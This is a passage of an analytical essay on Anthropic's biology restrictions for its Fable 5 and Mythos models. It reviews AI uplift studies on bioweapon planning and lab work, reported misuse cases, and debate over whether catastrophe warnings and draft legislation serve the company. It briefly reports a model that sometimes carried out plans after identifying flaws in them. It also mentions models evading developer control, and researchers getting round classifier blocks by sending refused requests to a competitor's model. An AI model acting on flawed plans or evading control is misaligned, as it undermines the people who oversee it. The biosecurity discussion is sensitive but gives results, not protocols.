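Another of the biologist's examples is less persuasive. VirBench consists of 120 requests for data on viruses, such as all the Ebola sequences from a certain place and period. In a post on Anthropic's website, Luebbert reported that models' average accuracy ranged from 16.9% to 91.3%, and that a new retrieval tool raised every system above 90%. The biologist saw little value in the tool because models would soon manage without it. Luebbert had acknowledged that this might happen very soon, but she explained why 91% is not good enough. When an older Claude model collected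 Ebola data for a study of the 2014 epidemic, one dataset had such large gaps that the estimated start of the outbreak moved back to 1922.

### What different tests can show

Uplift studies usually compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet. The tasks researchers assign limit what the results can show.

| Test | What a good result shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
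| Quiz | The model knows the subject | Whether a person could put the knowledge to use |
| Planning exercise | People write better plans with the model | Whether the plans would work in a laboratory |
| Laboratory trial | People complete more of the practical work with the model | Whether they could get the materials, avoid detection and carry out an attack |

Models now do extremely well on quizzes. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5, scored 56% on a virology test that included images, while experts averaged 22%.

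Novices can benefit from this knowledge when the task is done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues compared novices who could use AI models with novices who had only the internet. Across eight sets of tasks, those with models were about four times as accurate. They beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. But they did worse than the models did alone, so even on written questions they did not make full use of the help available.

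### Planning exercises

Early planning studies found little uplift. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reviewed the public evidence on models from 2023 and 2024. In the main studies, participants used a model to help plan a hypothetical biological attack:

| Study | Participants | Internet-only group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student exercise, 2023 | 9–12 students without scientific training | No | Suggested possible uplift |
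| RAND, 2024 | 45 people with varied expertise | Yes | No statistically significant uplift |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biology PhDs and 50 undergraduates | Yes | No statistically significant uplift |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Not specified | Yes | "Minor uplift", with unclear significance |

Peppin and colleagues concluded that the available evidence did not support popular fears about AI and biological weapons. They also argued that researchers should study the whole chain from intention to attack, because information is only an early part of it. They cited estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials.

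Several of the paper's authors work at AI companies, including Cohere and Mistral, which could benefit from lighter rules. Others come from universities and research institutes, and the paper acknowledges how little evidence there was. A result that is not statistically significant does not show that uplift is zero, particularly in small studies. In OpenAI's trial, PhD biologists with access to the model scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a 10-point scale than those without it, and students with access scored 0.25 points higher. The researchers could not rule out chance, but the difference was larger among the biologists, who already knew more.

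More recent models have produced clearer results. In Anthropic's 2025 trials, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefense experts gave the plans written with Claude Opus 4 much higher scores and found substantially fewer critical failures in them. In 2026 Anthropic tested a stronger model, Mythos Preview, with PhD-level biologists. Those who had the model scored 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. However, the graders judged none of the plans fully viable.

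These trials supersede Peppin and colleagues' finding that models add no measurable help to planning. They don't refute the argument about the whole chain of steps in an attack, because producing a better plan doesn't show that someone could carry it out. Anthropic itself calls written exercises "imperfect proxies" for real attacks.

Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic also ran an exercise with a beneficial goal, protecting crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. Six biologists with PhDs each worked with an expert in using AI. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, including two world-leading experts, and three did not. Two of the three generalist teams outperformed every specialist team. The teams did the work in 16 hours, and outside graders estimated that it would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

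Anthropic considered this its strongest single piece of evidence that the model might replace rare expertise, the ability described in its threshold for new weapons. The result is striking, but there were only six teams. All of them had the model, so the exercise could not show how the generalists would have done with only the internet, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

A separate exercise on catastrophic biological scenarios gave a less alarming result. Five three-person teams reported moderate to high uplift on most parts of the task, but every plan had critical gaps. Expert reviewers found that the model was overconfident, tended toward needlessly complicated designs and sometimes carried out plans after it had identified flaws in them. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of the threshold, mainly because of its weak original thinking and poor judgment. In September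 Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, with "some uncertainty".

### Laboratory trials

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial of uplift. From June to August 2025, the research organization Active Site gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience a series of tasks that modeled making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus.

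Half the participants, chosen at random, had only the internet, while the rest also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group they came from. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

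| | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completion rate that forecasters expected | 27% | 12% |

The groups in the first row differ by one person. The cell-growing result favored AI but narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants with AI also got further through the work, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with an uncertainty range from 0.74, which would mean AI was a hindrance, to 2.62.

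The participants' difficulties help explain why excellent quiz scores did not turn into much practical success. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to keep equipment sterile. When participants asked models to choose DNA fragments and other materials, the models frequently gave wrong answers. An expert might have noticed the errors, but novices often lack the knowledge to spot them.

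The trial could have missed a real benefit to novices from AI, because so few people finished that the researchers had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. The results do make a very large effect from mid-2025 models unlikely, at least for people like the participants. The researchers also supplied a working laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. But the participants used models older than Fable 5, and an attacker might have more than the trial's eight weeks.

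Anthropic co-sponsored this research through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The result supported Anthropic's warnings less than forecasters had expected, so there is little sign that the funding biased the research in the company's favor.

Two smaller studies add little evidence. Anthropic's 2024 pilot with eight participants found no uplift, although everyone did surprisingly well on the basic tasks. A later pilot with 10 employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory suggested a small benefit that could have been due to chance.

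A larger effect in the laboratory would not increase the danger by the same proportion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. Active Site's estimate of 1.4 times is far below that, though a trial with current models might give a different number.

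A 2026 review of 20 papers, 11 of them uplift trials, found a more serious gap in the evidence. None of the laboratory trials tested experts, or even people with some laboratory experience. Such people can ask better questions, recognize wrong answers and do the practical work, so they may gain dangerous abilities from AI before novices do.

This gap matters for Fable 5 because Anthropic introduced the broad block out of concern about well-resourced groups that might create new weapons, and a trial of beginners provides little evidence about such groups. The trial is more relevant to the narrower safeguards Anthropic already had against people with basic training making known weapons, and it suggests that the danger of this from mid-2025 models was modest. For expert groups, the public evidence is mostly written exercises and specialists' opinions. This makes uplift plausible but does not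 establish that Fable 5 offers help an attacker could find nowhere else. To support that claim, Anthropic would have to compare Fable 5 with rival models as well as with the internet.

### Predicting whether a virus shell will assemble

The virus-shell test that Anthropic cited when it launched Fable 5 came from work with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company. It concerns a harmless virus that doctors use to carry therapeutic genes into patients' cells. Scientists can alter the virus's protein shell to make it a better carrier, but many alterations prevent the shell from assembling.

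Dyno supplied 1,000 unpublished altered sequences, so the answers could not have been in the models' training data. Each model estimated the probability that each altered shell would assemble, and Dyno compared the estimates with laboratory results. In one version of the test, the models had to rely on their own biological knowledge. In others, they could use a specialized protein model or train one. Anthropic ran each version eight times per model.

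Mythos 5 had the best median score in every version, and it beat a standard use of the specialized protein model even when it relied only on its own knowledge. Some of the training data came from a different type of the virus and could mislead a model. Older Claude models did worse when they had that data, but Mythos 5's performance held steady. Anthropic took this as a sign of better scientific judgment.

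The result shows that a general AI model can make useful predictions about real viral proteins without special training, but not that it can design a dangerous virus. Shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, and a shell that assembles may still fail to enter cells, let alone spread between people or cause disease. Anthropic describes the skill as "necessary but insufficient" for more worrying kinds of design. NTI reports that specialized biological models still struggle to predict the effects of viral mutations.

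The test is weak support for treating Fable 5 differently from Opus 4.8, the model that answered its blocked biology questions at launch. Every Claude model since Sonnet 4.6, including Opus 4.8, had beaten the specialized protein model's reference score. Mythos 5 was better and more consistent, but Anthropic hasn't shown that the difference would matter to someone making a weapon.

Outside researchers share the broader concern that general models will make specialized tools easier to use. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI policy research center GovAI, warns that AI agents can help less experienced researchers operate biological design software. People who could not have used such software alone might benefit from it, even if the general model had no more knowledge of biology than before.

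### Five cases from Anthropic's own users

Tests cannot show whether anyone wants to misuse a model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described five cases of biological research that the company considered worrying, none of which involved Fable or Mythos.

- A grant application proposed making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The classifier blocked the request. Anthropic found that the work was meant for a military research institute, and that the researchers' access platform later sent requests Claude would refuse to a competitor's model.
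- A researcher planned experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's safeguards confined the work to two of its weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help with planning and data analysis.
- A user had Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour, for research into how viruses related to smallpox evade the immune system. The stated aim was to weaken the virus, and the classifier did not block the request.
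- A researcher used Claude to build a catalog of venom molecules and a system for designing new ones. The stated aim was to find painkillers and other medicines, but some of the molecules could have been used to paralyze people.
- A researcher redesigned toxins for a national research program and told Claude to keep descriptions of them vague in progress reports.

Anthropic banned the accounts it linked to these cases but did not claim the scientists intended harm. It acknowledged it could not reliably tell legitimate from harmful research in such technical areas. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, said of the chikungunya project: "What we don’t know is if the research was meant to be weaponised."

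The researchers' secrecy does not by itself show that they meant harm. Anthropic does not offer Claude in the countries where several of them worked, so even a scientist with peaceful aims would have had to hide their location to use it. The military connection and the deliberately vague reports are better grounds for suspicion, but military institutes also study vaccines, and a researcher may have ordinary reasons to keep unpublished work confidential.

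Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company took the cases as evidence that researchers linked to worrying state institutions want its models and will work around its controls to get them, but not as evidence of "the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude".

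For *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz interviewed two specialists who had read the report before publication. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense for biological and other weapons programs, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist and former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, said they provided real-world support for concerns about bad actors. Their agreement shows that people outside AI companies share the worry. However, Weber stated as fact what Anthropic said it did not know, and readers cannot check his description because the company withheld the names of the institutions and countries.

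Anthropic had reasons to withhold these details, because publishing them might have exposed innocent scientists to harm. It also withheld the techniques involved, since describing them could have helped others use them. As with the secret tests, independent specialists could examine the full evidence and say publicly whether they agree. Weber and Monarez reviewed the report, which is not the same as auditing the records behind it.

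The cases give mixed support to Anthropic's restrictions. The safeguards pushed the bird flu researcher toward weaker models, which probably reduced the help available. But the operators of the chikungunya researchers' platform regained access within days of a ban and used another company's model for the blocked requests. In the last three cases, classifiers that targeted known weapons let most of the work through. Anthropic concluded that it needed to verify its users' identities and keep enough data to detect misuse. Weber likewise wanted to limit AI tools with this level of biological ability to trusted researchers, an approach the cases support better than blocking a student's homework.

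### From a deadly weapon to extinction

All of this evidence concerns abilities that might contribute to a deadly outbreak, but extinction would require far more. The bird flu viruses in Anthropic's second case have killed roughly half of the people with confirmed infections, though they do not yet spread efficiently between humans. If such a virus infected everyone on Earth and killed half of them, about 4 billion people would survive.

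A worse pathogen would not necessarily cause human extinction. If it infected 95% of the world's population and killed 95% of those infected, about 90% of people would die (0.95 × 0.95), leaving nearly 800 million alive. Even the 99.99% death rate that the RAND team considered would leave survivors, and treatments developed during the outbreak could save more people.

The attacker would also need an unusual motive. A government with a weapons program generally wants to harm its enemies and spare its own people, so a disease that killed everyone would be useless to it. A doomsday cult might want such a disease but would find it much harder to make. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, had also attempted biological attacks and failed.

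AI could weaken this reassurance by giving small groups the abilities of a state program, or by helping someone design several new pathogens at once. Nobody can rule out either possibility for future models. But no uplift study has tested anything close to either, and the expert exercises with Mythos 5 produced plans with critical gaps even for much less ambitious attacks.

Anthropic did not cite extinction when it defended its biology block. In 2025, it described biological risk from AI as a "low-probability/high-impact" danger and said its own staff debated how large the risk was.

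## Whether warnings of catastrophe serve the companies that give them

Outsiders can check only part of the evidence behind Anthropic's biology block, so they have reason to ask what else the company gains by warning of disaster. Critics give three main answers. They say the warnings advertise the product, because a model that could help kill millions of people must be very capable. They also say the warnings distract the public from harm that AI already does. The third answer is regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the firms it should restrain. If lawmakers come to see AI as extremely dangerous, they may pass rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

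People often make all three charges at once, although they fit together badly. A company trying to distract politicians would hope that they left it alone, while one trying to shut out rivals would need them to act. Each charge also predicts something different about how the company behaves:

| Charge | What we should observe if it is true |
|---|---|
| Advertising | Warnings cluster around launches, go beyond what tests show, and win customers or investors |
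| Distraction | Companies say much more about future disasters than present harm, and concern about present harm weakens as a result |
| Shutting out rivals | The company seeks rules that weigh most on competitors and resists rules that weigh on itself |

Any of these could be true even if a company's leaders believe everything they say, since people repeat a sincere belief more readily when it is good for business.

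### GPT-2 and the charge of advertising

Before Anthropic was founded, critics had already accused OpenAI of using warnings as advertising. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time, but declined to release the full version because it feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. Newspapers described the model as too dangerous to release, and some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity, though the company had not suggested that GPT-2 could kill anyone.

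OpenAI then released the model in stages to watch for misuse, starting with a version of 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and releasing the full version of 1.5 billion in November. By then two graduate students had replicated the full model using about $50,000 worth of computing, so withholding the original offered little protection. OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although outside researchers had found that readers thought the model's text fairly credible and that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda.

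OpenAI got more attention than an ordinary research release would have brought, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company that July. But OpenAI had no product to sell in February and gave the model away within nine months. It also published evidence that weakened its own warning, which a company interested only in publicity would have had little reason to do. The lack of misuse is hard to interpret, because the delay may have given others time to prepare or the model may never have been very dangerous.

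Altman became OpenAI's chief executive the month after the GPT-2 announcement. In 2026 he accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" over Mythos. As a competitor, he had a motive to say this, and OpenAI also limits access to its most capable cyber models, but his criticism could still be right.

There was soon much more evidence of danger from Mythos than there had been from GPT-2. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the model's cyber abilities unprecedented. He writes that Trump administration officials had dismissed national security risks from AI for months, and that the debate shifted remarkably after Anthropic announced the model in April. Over the summer, leading companies also disclosed incidents in which AI agents hacked or probed websites. The warning therefore did not depend on Anthropic's word alone. It may still have been good advertising, since an accurate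 claim that a product is extraordinarily powerful can impress customers as much as an exaggerated one.

### How much Anthropic talks about danger

The Financial Times counted how often Anthropic and OpenAI used words related to risk, regulation or restrictions in official statements, articles and social media posts. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reports that these made up 5 in every 1,000 words from Anthropic and Amodei in 2026, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI and Altman.

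The count shows that Anthropic talks about these subjects far more than OpenAI does, but it gives little evidence of why. It includes words about regulation and restrictions, so an announcement that Anthropic was loosening a safeguard could raise the total. A company would score highly whether it sincerely feared its technology or had found that fear was good marketing. The comparison also gives some reason to doubt that the warnings are advertising. If talk of danger sold AI models, OpenAI would have an obvious reason to copy Anthropic, yet it used such words about one-eighth as often.

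A more convincing version of the charge is that Anthropic sells itself as the careful developer, and carefulness is worth paying for only if the product is dangerous. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic wanted to show that a company could build carefully and still succeed, and "to make safety something on which AI companies compete". He also acknowledges that the company's advocacy brings accusations of hype and regulatory capture. His race to the top works only if safety helps a company win staff or customers, so the plan includes some commercial benefit. That benefit gives Anthropic a reason to keep drawing attention to danger, even when the evidence for a particular danger is weak.

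Investors' reactions do little to settle whether such warnings serve the companies that give them. On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and would delay part of its next model's training by at least six weeks. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading, to $98.85. But they had already risen more than 10% before the announcement, from below $83 the previous week to about $91.50, the price implied by the 8% rise. One morning's trading shows at most that investors did not expect the delay to seriously damage the company.

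### Whether warnings distract from present harms

Kayser-Bril (2026) wrote *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* for AlgorithmWatch, an organization that investigates automated decision-making. He argues that AI executives draw attention to a speculative disaster so that discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information seem minor and only its makers seem able to control the technology. He compares AI companies with the cigarette makers whose executives met in New York in December 1953 and who answered evidence of harm by calling for more research.

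Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly a sequence of events. Neither a 2016 US government document nor a 2021 European Commission document listed the collapse of society among AI's risks. In March 2023, Musk and others called for a moratorium on new models, but none of the executives who signed the call observed it. By that September, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen was repeating the language of the extinction statement and praising voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Kayser-Bril writes that the Commission later pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

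Policymakers' language clearly changed, but the companies' warnings were not the only possible cause. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, giving millions of people their first experience of a capable AI system. European lawmakers finished the AI Act after von der Leyen's speech and kept its rules on discrimination and other present harms. The Commission made its main proposal to delay some of those rules in November 2025, more than two years after the speech, when European politicians were worried about competitiveness. Kayser-Bril himself doubts that the companies planned this in secret and thinks it more likely that they saw the story's power and used it.

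He also notes that the nuclear industry always played down its catastrophic risks, which he takes as a sign of how new the AI companies' strategy is. But the nuclear example also shows that businesses with dangerous products usually expect talk of catastrophe to hurt them, which makes it less likely that AI companies chose such talk purely for profit.

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, has made a related argument for longer. She and her co-authors on an influential paper about the risks of language models responded to the 2023 call for a moratorium by saying that it ignored harm already under way, including the exploitation of workers, the taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. In *The AI Con*, a 2025 book with the sociologist Alex Hanna, Bender argues that people who predict doom and people who promise abundance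 both wrongly believe that today's systems are on the way to superhuman intelligence.

Bender questions whether the danger is real as well as who benefits from warnings about it. Even sincere warnings waste attention if she is right about the danger, but a real danger would remain regardless of who benefits from the warnings. Her list of present harms is well founded either way, and a company should not escape responsibility for them by discussing something worse.

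Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim that talk of extinction makes people care less about present harm. Their three online experiments, published in 2025, involved 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. The experiments measured readers' opinions after one exposure, so they cannot show whether such warnings change how legislators divide their limited time, which is the hardest part of the charge to test.

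Most large companies do not act as if warnings were profitable. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched public documents from 200 of the world's 1,000 largest listed companies (the top 100 and a random 100 of the next 900) for any acknowledgement of 24 kinds of AI risk. They found none at 32% of the top 100, and they estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledge no AI risk, with a likely range of 54–70%. Some of these companies may still manage AI risks that they don't mention publicly.

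The researchers' figures for companies that develop general-purpose AI are more relevant to the distraction charge. Of these companies, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination but only 15% acknowledged the risk of misalignment, the reverse of what we would expect if they were using distant dangers to hide present ones. The result doesn't cover Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies that critics most often accuse, because neither had listed its shares when the researchers drew the sample.

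Saeri and colleagues also found that almost no company acknowledged either of two risks that experts had judged among the most severe: the concentration of power among those who control advanced AI, and the race to deploy it at the expense of safety. Companies seem least willing to discuss the dangers that come from their own ambitions. That complaint is better supported than the claim that they talk about extinction to hide all other risks. Amodei is a partial exception, since he has named AI companies as a source of risk.

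### Alexander's reply

Alexander argued in October 2026 that all three charges are "clearly false". He said that experts outside the big companies are just as worried as those inside, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that a real plot of this kind would be "incredibly dumb".

He supports his claim about independent experts with the high estimates of risk in the 2024 survey of AI researchers, who were mostly academics. He also cites Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, and Bengio, who turned to activism the same year. Others risked or gave up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, probably gave up millions.

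This is strong evidence that the companies did not invent the fear. It does not show that outsiders are "just as" worried, because Alexander gives no comparable figures for people who work at the companies. Financial interest can also lead people to play down the risk, so if it is a reason to doubt warnings, it is also a reason to doubt reassurances. Alexander points out that LeCun, the most prominent skeptic among the pioneers of deep learning, runs a $3 billion AI company.

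The record supports Alexander's point about timing. He cites a 62-page transcript from October 2013 in which Amodei, who did not yet work in technology, joined the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and others in debating how to deal with superintelligence. In early 2015, months before OpenAI was founded, Altman described superhuman AI as probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei told an interviewer that he feared a race in which developers neglected safety. He hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories that would work with an international body. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise money and win.

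David Krueger, an AI researcher, made the same point to Canadian members of parliament. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, he called the claim that extinction warnings are a corporate stunt "demonstrably false", because concern about extinction goes back decades. But he acknowledged that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product, and that the desire to make "tons of money" is one reason they keep building AI.

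Krueger's version is more accurate than Alexander's. Amodei and Altman warned of the danger before they had products to sell, so they didn't invent it to sell them. They could still have decided later when to emphasize it, how strongly to state it or which regulation to link it to. Fear of AI also helped both companies from the start by attracting money and staff to laboratories that promised to be careful.

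Alexander's last point is strong. A company that tells the government its product might kill everyone gives the government a reason to take the product away, and one that wanted only to impress customers could boast about coding or drug discovery at much lower risk. But companies do adopt foolish strategies, and a strategy can look sensible until its drawbacks become clear. The critics could also be right without any plot, if a company had several true things to say and chose the ones that helped it most. Events in June 2026 gave some idea of how Anthropic's choice could hurt it.

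### The US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale on June 9. The next day Amodei proposed giving the government the power to block dangerous models. On June 12 the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both models offline for everyone.

Export controls exist to protect national security and foreign policy, and US rules can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export even inside the country. The order was therefore based on who could use the models, not on a finding that they were too dangerous for anyone to use, although for a time it kept everyone from using them. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes Politico's description of a decision made "in a whirlwind series of phone calls" between officials and Anthropic's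 executives. Such a decision gives outsiders much less to examine than a published evaluation or a court ruling would.

The shutdown was temporary, and Fable 5 was available again by early August, when Anthropic narrowed its biology block. New versions of both models followed in September. Anthropic developed its access program for biologists with the government and at first admitted only US organizations. This suggests foreign access remained a concern.

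Ars Technica reported that some technologists blamed Anthropic's own rhetoric, especially its warnings about Mythos. This explanation is plausible because officials had heard for two months that models of this class endangered national security, and Anthropic, which made them, was the main source of that claim. Some forecasters had read Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview in the same way.

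The timing suggests that wider access prompted the order more directly than the warnings did. Anthropic had been warning about Mythos since April, while only a limited group could use it, but the order came three days after a model of the same class went on general sale. That release changed the risk as well as the publicity. Anthropic's poor relations with the administration may also have played a part. The warnings probably made officials readier to act, but nobody has shown that they would have left an equally capable model alone if its maker had kept quiet.

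Losing its two best models for weeks was a serious commercial setback for Anthropic, which is good evidence against the idea that warnings are free publicity. It is weaker evidence about the company's motives, because Anthropic may not have expected the order when it gave the warnings. Its later actions are better evidence of its motives, since by then it knew that a government that took its warnings seriously could shut down its products.

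### The June proposal and whom it would burden

When Amodei made his proposal in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Amodei wanted outside testers to examine powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The testers could be a government agency or private organizations that the government authorized and inspected. He also asked for protection against political favoritism in decisions to block models.

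The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that the proposed rules would cover models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, but only if the developer earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. They would apply to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta. Penalties would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

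A rule with those limits would not stop start-ups from competing, because they would be exempt until they were large. This is the clearest evidence against the capture charge. Anthropic took a similar position when it endorsed California's SB 53, approving of the bill's exemptions for start-ups and smaller companies, which it said should not bear unnecessary burdens.

The rule could still favor the biggest companies it covers, because a fixed cost takes a smaller share of their revenue. If testing cost a hypothetical $20 million a year, a developer with $500 million in revenue would spend 4% of it on compliance, while one with $50 billion would spend 0.04%. A developer that publishes its model's weights would also face a harder test, because it cannot add safeguards to copies that people have already downloaded. This difference would have a sound safety reason, but it would also suit Anthropic,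 which does not publish its models' weights.

Anthropic's record on state laws does not suggest that it simply wants weak rules for itself. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that it backed a Massachusetts bill that OpenAI objected to, preferring a requirement like the one in Illinois. According to 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), a Chinese news report, Amodei wrote in a December post that Anthropic had also pushed for laws stronger than SB 53 in Florida, Tennessee, Utah and Louisiana.

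In the same post, Amodei said that in 2024 he had personally written several alternative structures for SB 1047, an earlier California safety bill, along with most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments, and had called the governor about the bill. In a widely shared reply, one critic asked why the head of a private AI company was designing US law and accused him of seeking control over who could develop AI. Other critics said his real target was open models.

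Anthropic's proposed amendments to SB 1047 would have weakened an important part of the bill by limiting the state's power to punish developers before any harm had occurred. After lawmakers accepted some of its changes, the company said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the governor vetoed it. A company that helps write a law for its own industry may be contributing knowledge that legislators lack or protecting itself, and Anthropic was probably doing both.

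### The October draft bill

On October 16 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The company confirmed the draft was its own and said it represented the proposals it had made publicly since June. Under the draft, the government could block only models that posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls.

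Johnstone (2026), in *Anthropic Would Kill 50 Humans To Roll Out The Next AI Model*, took the threshold to mean that the company would accept 50 deaths to release a new model, and calculated a value of $20 million per life. This misreads the draft, in which the two figures, both taken from California law by Anthropic, were alternative triggers for one emergency power. A company that caused a single death could still face a lawsuit.

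In California, these numbers help define which dangers a developer must plan for and report, but in Anthropic's draft of the federal bill, they would limit when anyone could stop a model. A threshold low enough to require a safety plan may be too high for an emergency power, particularly when the danger must also be imminent. None of the hacking incidents that companies disclosed over the summer appears to have come near the threshold. Requiring the danger to be imminent is a particular problem for extinction risk, because people might lose control of AI systems gradually and be unable to correct the mistake by the time the danger was obvious.

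Many of the angriest critics were advocates of AI safety. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in the House in July:

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | The Commerce Department, after a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk" | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks and proves its case |
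| Outside evaluators | Must meet standards or licensing requirements | Register with the Commerce Department but certify themselves |
| State laws on frontier AI | Overrides them, with exceptions such as child safety | Similar, and also aims to stop states from suspending models over catastrophic risk |

The description of the Commerce Department's power under the FRONTIER Act comes from CFO Dive. Under Anthropic's draft, the court would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators, but would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", noted that it did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, expected the self-certified evaluators to compete by offering companies the cheapest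 and least demanding audits. The companies would pay the evaluators, but the fee could not depend on the result.

The draft also fell short of what Anthropic had asked for in June. Amodei's essay called for private evaluators whom the government would authorize and inspect, but the draft gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for them. He thought four dangers could justify blocking a model, including automated research, which was not among the draft's three grounds. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted state rules to remain unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as the company's own proposal. The draft would have overridden parts of state laws that Anthropic had helped to pass.

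Hashim credits the draft with good provisions on company security and automated research, but he concludes that business interests won out over safety. He thinks Anthropic was protecting itself from a "capricious executive branch", which is a different accusation from saying it wanted to shut out rivals. The draft would mainly have restrained federal agencies and state governments, to the benefit of every large developer. It would also have barred any other federal agency or official from suspending a model, which seems to cover an order like the one in June.

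Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft would leave export controls and other national security powers in place. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his statement at length. Cimino said that courts should guard against abuse of such a substantial power, but that the bar should not be so high that the government could never use it. He promised to revise the language on state laws and said the thresholds were open to further discussion.

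Mowshowitz objects that a mistake with a frontier model may be irreversible, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards. He thinks the June order proves that it already can, though in a terrible way that damaged relations with allies. He would prefer a formal power that companies could quickly challenge. Such a power would address Anthropic's legitimate complaint about arbitrary decisions without requiring officials to win a case while the danger grew. It also seems closer than Anthropic's draft to what Amodei described in June, when he compared AI to aircraft.

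In December Amodei accepted responsibility for the mistakes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that he had not read the text and thought his team had gone beyond its task of answering requests from congressional offices. He said the draft's language on state laws was too broad. He also said the draft was never a serious attempt to pass a law, but Anthropic's spokesperson had told reporters in October that Congress should act on these "sensible policies". His account may explain some of the loose drafting, but it doesn't fully explain why so many of the weak points favored the company.

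### How to recognize a self-serving policy

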